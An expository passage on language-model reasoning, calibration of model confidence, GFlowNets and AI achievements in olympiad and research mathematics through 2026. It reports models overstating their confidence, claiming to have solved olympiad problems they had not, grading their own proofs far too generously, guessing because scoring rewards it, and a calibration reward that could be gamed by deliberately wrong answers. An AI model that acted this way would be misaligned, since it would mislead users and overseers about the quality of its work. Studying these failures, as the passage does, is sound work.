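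The researchers then combined the versions without further training. Both answer each question, and a program chooses the answer whose token probabilities show less uncertainty and less variation in uncertainty. The combination beat the separate models on nearly all the tests. The method resembles De Neys's idea that uncertainty triggers deliberation, but it always generates both answers, whereas a person who is sure of an intuition can stop there.

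### Learning how long to think

A single model can save that effort by adjusting the length of its own reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cites about half a dozen methods for doing this, several of which use reinforcement learning. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each thousand tokens loses 0.01. Another 5,000 tokens are worth writing if they raise the chance of success from 60% to 80%, since the expected gain of 0.20 exceeds the penalty of 0.05. They are not worth writing if they raise it from 97% to 99%, since the expected gain is only 0.02.

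Even without an explicit penalty on length, the token limit in training affects how much a model writes. Yang found that a version of ProRL trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens learned to fit its answers within that limit. Polaris-1.7B, trained with a longer limit, learned to write more and ran out of tokens more often than the model it started from. A model can therefore learn to think for longer or shorter without a separate part to control this, although the length it learns may suit the training limit better than the question.

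### A separate module for System 2

The most literal way to apply the System 1 account is to build a second network. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, paired a language model with a "coprocessor". The coprocessor reads the model's internal activity and sends back a short series of vectors, usually 16, which the model uses to predict the next tokens. This exchange replaces written steps and produces no text.

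In the best version, the researchers trained both networks together. They compared it with a single network that had the same number of extra vectors but about half as many parameters. With GPT-2 as the first network, the pair averaged 48.5% on five general tests and the single network 48.1%. The pair's lead was larger with a small Qwen model, 49.4% to 40.7%, but continued training had damaged some of that model's earlier abilities, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. On GSM8K, the pair did about as well as the single network or slightly better. A single network with as many parameters as the two combined did better than the pair.

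Adding more vectors did not make reasoning more reliable either. In one task, the model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, as in 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65. Every design became much less accurate as the list grew from three numbers to five.

This is evidence against the strong reading's claim that a different architecture is needed, and it supports Bengio and Hu's doubt that a separate System 2 network would be practical. The networks had only 124 million and 600 million parameters, so a larger pair might behave differently. The two networks also had not divided the work, because their training did not reward it. When the researchers changed the objective to make the vectors specialise, the pair showed clearer signs of reasoning on number puzzles but became worse at predicting ordinary text.

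## Measuring and training a model's uncertainty

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model for being right, regardless of how sure it was. Bengio and Whitammer list robust estimates of uncertainty, along with reasoning, among the System 2 abilities that deep learning lacked. A solver needs such estimates to decide which step to check, which approach to explore and when to stop. Suppose a solution has eight steps, seven with a 99% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance. The whole solution then has about a 75% chance of being right. Making sure of the doubtful step raises this to 93%, while making sure of any other step leaves it at about 75%.

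### Calibration and the Brier score

Uncertainty about a mathematical answer is epistemic, meaning that more evidence or thought could remove it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has given an answer, it is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing time can still be unsure which.

One answer cannot show whether a stated confidence of 70% was reasonable, but a thousand answers can. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and the same test works for a model. Researchers usually sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

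calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

If a model states 90% confidence in half its answers and gets 70% of them right, and states 60% confidence in the other half and gets 50% of those right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. A model that is right 73% of the time and always states 73% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks answers, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 when every right answer receives a higher confidence than every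 wrong one.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For a stated confidence q, it is (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, averaged over all the answers, so lower is better. Take an answer that is right 30% of the time:

- Stating 0.3 costs 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 on average.
- Stating 1 costs 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

If the true chance is p and the model states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a model can't lower its expected penalty by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

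### Where to find a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why next-token training tends to make these probabilities accurate. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 0.1 to the only alternative, its average loss is 0.76. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.61, so training pushes the probability toward 0.7. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training, and much less so after reinforcement learning.

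Written steps make the method unreliable for another reason. Once a model has written "12 × 2 = 24", it will give 24 a very high probability as the final answer, even if the 12 should have been a 9. The token probability then measures whether the answer follows from the written steps, and hardly reflects doubts about those steps.

A model can also state its confidence as a percentage. In 2022 Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do this, using its actual accuracy as the target. Damani and colleagues report that later work found chat models' stated confidence to be better calibrated than their token probabilities but still too high. The numbers can be crude. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidences that ordinary chat models stated were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

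Another approach is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that answers without enough knowledge tends to give arbitrary answers that contradict one another. Mistral's five different answers to the duck problem would have been a clear warning. Majority voting uses the same samples to choose an answer, and the size of the majority also measures confidence.

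Comparing answers word for word would count "18 dollars" and "Janet makes $18" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by first grouping the answers that mean the same thing. If a share pᵢ of the samples falls in group i, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If ten sampled answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is about 1.16 bits. It is zero if all ten agree and 3.32 bits if they are all different. The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.2 did when it miscopied rows of checkers.

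Researchers can also train a linear probe on the network's internal activity, or a second network similar to Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, to judge the answer. Damani and colleagues compared several of these methods on mathematics, using Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning on 15,000 problems. The figures are averages over GSM8K and two other datasets.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Ranking | Brier score | Calibration error |
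|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| After ordinary training, stated | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Same model, token probability | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Same model, linear probe | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Same model, second network | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A model with 72.9% accuracy that always claimed to be certain would score about 0.27 on the last two measures, so the trained model's stated confidence was almost uninformative. Its calibration error was lower than the base model's mainly because more of its answers were right. The probe did better using only the model's internal activity, so the network contained information about its likely mistakes that its stated percentages left out.

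### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame part of this overconfidence on how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They examined ten popular tests, including MATH and a harder set called Omni-MATH, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

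They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. If the penalty is t/(1 − t), an answer with a chance p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 problems. On the other 40, one model makes guesses that are right 10% of the time, and the other says it doesn't know.

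| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −260 | 60 |

Ordinary grading puts the guesser first, although it gives 36 wrong answers and the other model gives none.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. When told the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

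They also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, without a stated rule, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would show a decline. These were questions of fact, such as the years someone held office, and a model can't work out a forgotten date as it might work out a sum.

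The grading argument shows that developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from that preference. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the grade directly changes the network. Under the right-or-wrong reward that DeepSeek used for R1, "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never earns less than admitting uncertainty.

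### Problems that have no answer

If the duck problem left out the price of an egg, a model should say that it can't be solved. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

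The guessing argument would predict this, because training problems with checkable answers are nearly always solvable. A model trained only on solvable problems has no reason to learn when to give up. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem can be solved, although they fail to indicate this in their answers. Part of the remedy may therefore be to train models to use information they already have.

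### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to do this. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and pays

reward = 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer

reward = −q² for a wrong one

An answer that is right 30% of the time scores 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.3, and 0.3 − 0.70 = −0.40 if it states 1. In general, a model that states the true probability p that its answer is right scores p² on average. This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

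Under earlier methods that rewarded only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. With the RLCR reward, that strategy earns nothing, while an honest guess earns a little. This would change if the penalty were the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. An honest answer at 30% confidence would then earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer, which would still earn zero, would again be the better choice.

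On the mathematics tests, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell only from 72.9% to 72.7%. The second network had the same calibration error and was better at ranking answers, but RLCR doesn't require running an extra network. A version of RLCR first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis reduced the error to 0.08.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On five tests outside mathematics, the calibration error was 0.45 for the base model, 0.49 after ordinary training and 0.25 after RLCR. The version with the extra practice reached 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

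Damani and colleagues tested whether the new reward was needed or whether asking a model to analyse its uncertainty was enough. They used models trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Asking the ordinarily trained model for this analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

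Weighting each answer's vote by the RLCR model's stated confidence also gave higher accuracy across seven datasets than an ordinary majority vote. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had gained nothing from weighting PaLM's votes by the probability of each chain of thought. The RLCR model still sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that could not both be right, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

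Models trained with RLCR can still be overconfident on harder problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard RLCR left average confidence 23.0 points above accuracy on MinervaMath, a difficult test, and 29.1 points above it on a general reasoning test. A preliminary stage of training on confidence gave the model a better starting point, which cut the gap on the general reasoning test to 7.8 points and also reduced the gap on MinervaMath. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes a reward that uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as at the end.

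### Sampling in proportion to reward

Calibration rewards train a model to attach a numerical confidence to a single answer. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio's group introduced in 2021, represent uncertainty through the variety of their outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to find the output with the highest reward, whereas a GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If three proofs have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, it should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

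Bengio, in *Generative Flow Networks*, compares the process to water running through branching channels. Suppose one opening move leads to the proofs worth 6 and 1, and another leads to the proof worth 3. Of the ten units of water that enter at the start, seven flow through the first move and three through the second. The network chooses each branch in proportion to its flow, so it takes the first move with probability 7/10 and then the best proof with probability 6/7, which gives that proof a 60% chance overall. A realistic problem has too many outcomes to add up, so the network has to learn the flows from examples of complete paths and their rewards.

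If the reward for an explanation is its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicts the evidence, then by Bayes' rule the network will sample each explanation in proportion to its probability given the evidence. Two rival explanations that fit equally well will both keep appearing, whereas a method that maximises reward may settle on one of them and seem certain. Bengio presented this in 2023, in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, as a route to System 2 deep learning.

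*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. In a simple first test, the researchers prompted GPT-J for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model produced some numbers far more often than others. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to avoid invalid answers but left the bias, because every valid number earned the same reward however often the model produced it. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly even. Its KL divergence from a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how much the two differ, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

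For reasoning, they treated the chain of thought as a hidden variable. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is a sum over every possible chain Z:

p(Y | X) = sum over Z of p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z)

Nobody can list all the chains, so a GFlowNet learns to sample those that contribute most to the sum. During training, the reward for a chain is the probability the original language model gives to that chain followed by the correct answer. The system can then sample several chains for a new question and combine their answers. This resembles the division Bengio and Hu proposed between a world model, here the language model, and an inference machine, here the GFlowNet.

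With 50 worked examples, the method beat both imitation of the examples and ordinary reinforcement learning by 63% on integer arithmetic in which the model could use an external tool. It also did better on problems unlike those in training. With ten labelled examples, it was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than imitation at judging whether sentences were subjective. These results come from a six-billion-parameter model with very little training data, on tasks much easier than competition mathematics. The method also relies on the original model's probabilities, so if that model gives a faulty argument a high probability, the GFlowNet will sample it often.

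It is unclear whether any leading developer has adopted GFlowNets at scale. DeepSeek did not use them for R1, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. The problem GFlowNets address remains. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that ordinary reinforcement learning can concentrate most of a model's probability on a single output, and proposes training models to reason about a distribution of answers. This concentration would help explain why Yue and colleagues' trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when both had hundreds of attempts.

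### How well current models judge themselves

Models have become better at withholding answers to factual questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12%, which is still more than half of the questions it does not get right. For two versions of Gemini 4, that share is only 4%. A low share does not show that a model knows much, since the next lowest, 8%, belongs to a model whose name indicates just 1.7 billion parameters.

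The evidence on reasoning tasks is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right in five reasoning models from 2025, compared with 0.48 for other models. But a model with a high correlation can still be overconfident, because confidence that is always 20 points too high rises and falls with accuracy. In the same experiments, overconfidence grew as questions got harder.

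Other tests from 2026 found larger problems. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model that was well calibrated overall, although Claude 4.5 Opus had a calibration error of only 0.05 when it was nearly certain. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was loose enough that better reasoning alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

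Extra thinking does not reliably help either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after they solved a problem. The later estimate was often better, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. A long argument can apparently raise a model's confidence in its conclusion whether or not the argument is sound.

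Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may give a better measure of its uncertainty. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their confidence, the effort a task had required, their ability and several other qualities. Across 38 tasks, effort ratings often predicted failure better than confidence ratings did, especially on reasoning tasks, and they were less optimistic. On hard tasks, the best rating for each model improved ranking by an average of 7 to 9 points over confidence, though some of that gain comes from choosing the best rating after seeing the results.

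The most demanding test so far used unsolved problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They later excluded 13, most of which had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false answer. The model attempted the rest over the next three weeks.

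| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

By its own estimates, the model should have solved about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine, with proofs or counterexamples that Lean checked. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as a full proof. In the problem it rated at 90%, the reduction led to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

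Khaitan and colleagues note that mathematicians also misjudge open problems, sometimes for years, but they did not ask any mathematicians to rate the same list. The results also don't cover problems the model would have rated below 50%. The model's ranking was much better than its percentages. A solved problem had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, though that figure is rough because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. Still, trying only the 17 problems rated at 75% or more would have produced four of the nine solutions with a fifth of the attempts.

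## The record in competitions and research mathematics

GSM8K and the AIME score only the final number, so a model can earn full marks with a faulty argument. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, judges assess the written proof, as mathematicians do in research. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth up to seven points each. AI systems scored 28 of the 42 points in 2024 and all 42 in 2026. By the end of 2026, they had also played a large part in settling several famous open problems.

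### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company's geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

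AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, and DeepMind trained it in a loop. A version of Google's Gemini model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing enough variants to yield tens of millions of formal statements. Even a bad translation could be used for training, because the system could try to prove or disprove it. A second network then searched for proofs. Lean displayed what remained to be proved, the network suggested a step, and Lean either carried it out or rejected it. A tree search, related to the one that plays Go, chose which partial proofs to continue. DeepMind then trained the network on the proofs that Lean had accepted, which made it more likely to suggest good steps and helped it prove harder statements.

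To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the network might suggest treating even and odd numbers separately, and Lean would then display two smaller goals. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k). If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). Once Lean confirms both equations, the proof is complete. If the network had omitted the odd numbers, Lean would list that case as unproved.

The loop resembles the exchange between intuition and checking that Bengio and Whitammer had described four months earlier. But people had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on problems that contestants had to finish in hours. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants and trained on them while it worked on the contest.

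### Proofs in ordinary language

Models that wrote their proofs in prose were far behind at first. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the US olympiad of March 2025 soon after the problems came out, so the solutions were unlikely to be in the training data. Each model attempted all six problems four times, and former members of national IMO teams graded the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points. The other models earned less than 5%, including DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 79.8% on the AIME.

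Many of the proofs had gaps in their logic. Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, though such patterns can fail. The formula n² + n + 41, for example, gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². The main reward in R1's training did not depend on the reasoning, so it did little to favor proving a pattern over guessing it.

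The models also consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. When Petrov and colleagues used models to grade the proofs, the models awarded up to 20 times as many points as the human graders. On olympiad proofs, the reasoning models of early 2025 were therefore still bad at checking steps and estimating their own uncertainty, two of the abilities described as missing in the System 1 account.

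Four months later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal score, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both companies used experimental models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. Neither published enough about its methods to separate the effect of better training from the effect of more computation at answer time.

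Experiments with a public model allow a closer comparison. "Proof or Bluff?" found that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 13 points on the 2025 IMO problems. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had the same model repeatedly criticise and revise its own proofs, and reported complete solutions to five of the six problems. The gain came from prompts, extra steps and an outside procedure that made the model check its work. This supports the weak reading, since the model could evidently find many of its own mistakes when made to look for them.

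In July 2026 two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei, announced perfect scores on that year's IMO problems, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Chen notes that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in its family and still in beta. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the contest, says that the companies had a deadline for submitting answers and received the problems after the contestants had finished. RedNote said that the rules strictly forbade human intervention and that the organisers graded the proofs.

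An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to four other leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each, though his trial was outside the official grading. If even a light model can get full marks, the olympiad has become too easy to distinguish between the best systems.

### From the olympiad to open problems

The people who set an olympiad problem already know a fairly short solution, but an open problem may not have one. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial formulas have an inverse that is also polynomial. A counterexample may be very hard to find, but checking one takes only algebra.

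On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity such as speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's answer was that blow-up can occur. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the immediate argument over how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. TechSpot puts the computing cost at millions of dollars.

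OpenAI's result came with a written proof and a Lean proof that did not match. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two. They argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may give no evidence about the written argument, because the Lean proof can establish the theorem in a different way while the written proof contains an error.

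#### Two hardness hypotheses

In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. The first concerned the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and theorists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network, which simple methods do in about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

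The improvement is too small to matter in practice. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even if it had no extra overhead. The result matters in theory because computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster methods.

#### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

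ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Each of these other points has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the real part is always 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that it never exceeds some fixed number θ below 1.

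The error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. There are about 3.6 × 10¹¹⁷ primes below 10¹²⁰. If θ is 1/2, the estimate is off by at most about 10⁶⁰. If θ is 11/12, it may be off by as much as 10¹¹⁰, which is still a tiny fraction of the total.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. Almost all of them came from a simple prompt to a model, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. The results include two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of which is called the "11/12 manuscript", presumably after its value of θ. In Quanta's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker one.

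The proof depended partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed for a different problem in number theory. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn says he did not expect to see them in the proof and believes the 11/12 manuscript is correct. Two weeks after the release, he thought it was too early to tell whether the method would help with the full hypothesis.

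#### The Riemann hypothesis

Another company later proved the full hypothesis by a different way of working. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had long been fascinated by the problem, used an unreleased version of Claude. Torres describes months of repeated attempts under his guidance. Quanta Magazine also gives his expertise a major role, although by his own account Claude eventually left him behind. He had the result on 16 November and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The proof covers a stronger statement, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

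The full hypothesis was proved about six weeks after the October release. TechSpot reports that, after that release, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had predicted that people and AI working together might prove it by 2050.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also used AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that blows up, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had expected this to be one possible route.

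### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof was confirmed in less time than anyone would have needed to read it. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within a day.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the statement already in Lean's Mathlib library, which experts had vetted long before. Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did.

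The third is whether the code proves that statement rather than one that only looks like it. A long library could contain an unnoticed change to a definition. For instance, replacing the zeta function with a function that has no troublesome zeros would make the theorem trivial. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the library with a clean copy of Mathlib's statement, and both found the two identical.

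The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean itself. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence that the Riemann hypothesis is proved.

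Checking proofs in Lean removes the danger of compounding errors that LeCun described. At 99.99% accuracy per line, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 1,700 mistakes, any of which could invalidate the proof. Lean identifies the lines that fail, and the model can keep revising them until they all pass.

AI also helped to find possible errors in proofs written in prose. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. This does not refute the proof, but it suggests much better performance than that of models in early 2025, which gave wrong proofs far too many points when grading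 them.

### Old ideas and compact ones

People posed the Navier–Stokes, Jacobian and 3SUM questions, just as they did the Riemann hypothesis. So none of these successes shows that AI can choose interesting conjectures, an ability Bengio and Whitammer wanted it to have.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that models can invent abstractions. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's model found hidden connections between old ones. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". OpenAI's model clearly doesn't have the trouble combining skills that models in *OMEGA* had. The lack of new concepts is no criticism of the proof, since much good human mathematics also combines known ideas.

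At first sight, the proof of the full hypothesis is far from compact. Besides the Lean code, Alpöge had Claude write versions in ordinary language, which came to more than 250,000 pages. He called the prose an unreadable travesty and did not release it.

The new argument is probably shorter than the Lean library suggests, because the library depends directly only on Mathlib and has to include everything else the proof uses. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". A paper for specialists would cite most of this in a few lines. Alpöge expects a massive simplification, probably very soon.

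The prose is harder to excuse, because an explanation can cite known theorems instead of proving them again. Claude evidently did not produce a short account of its main ideas when Alpöge asked for a readable version. It may have failed at abstraction or only at writing, and nobody can tell which until mathematicians find out whether a short account exists. By contrast, Tao lists a human-readable proof that the related Euler equations for fluids can also blow up, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote with heavy AI assistance.

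### Understanding and proving

Mathematicians had begun to object to unreadable results before the Riemann proof appeared. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because people could usually solve them only by developing new methods, which others then simplified and taught. The medallists fear that a stream of true-or-false verdicts would leave out that process. They also object to rushed announcements that don't isolate new ideas or cite the earlier work behind them.

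Eight days earlier, Tao (2026) had described how this might happen with the Navier–Stokes problem. A solution would change little in weather forecasting or other practical work, where engineers already know what their simulations can and cannot do. The problem mattered as a source of new mathematics, and Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose.

The declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections will not age well. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages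 that no individual can fully absorb. He says groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way.

The two Riemann results give each side some support. Within two weeks of OpenAI's release, experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof and were studying how far its method could go, much as Nguyen would expect. The full proof is much harder to absorb, and Tao ranked it last of three new results by how well people had "digested" them. But mathematicians began studying it quickly. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

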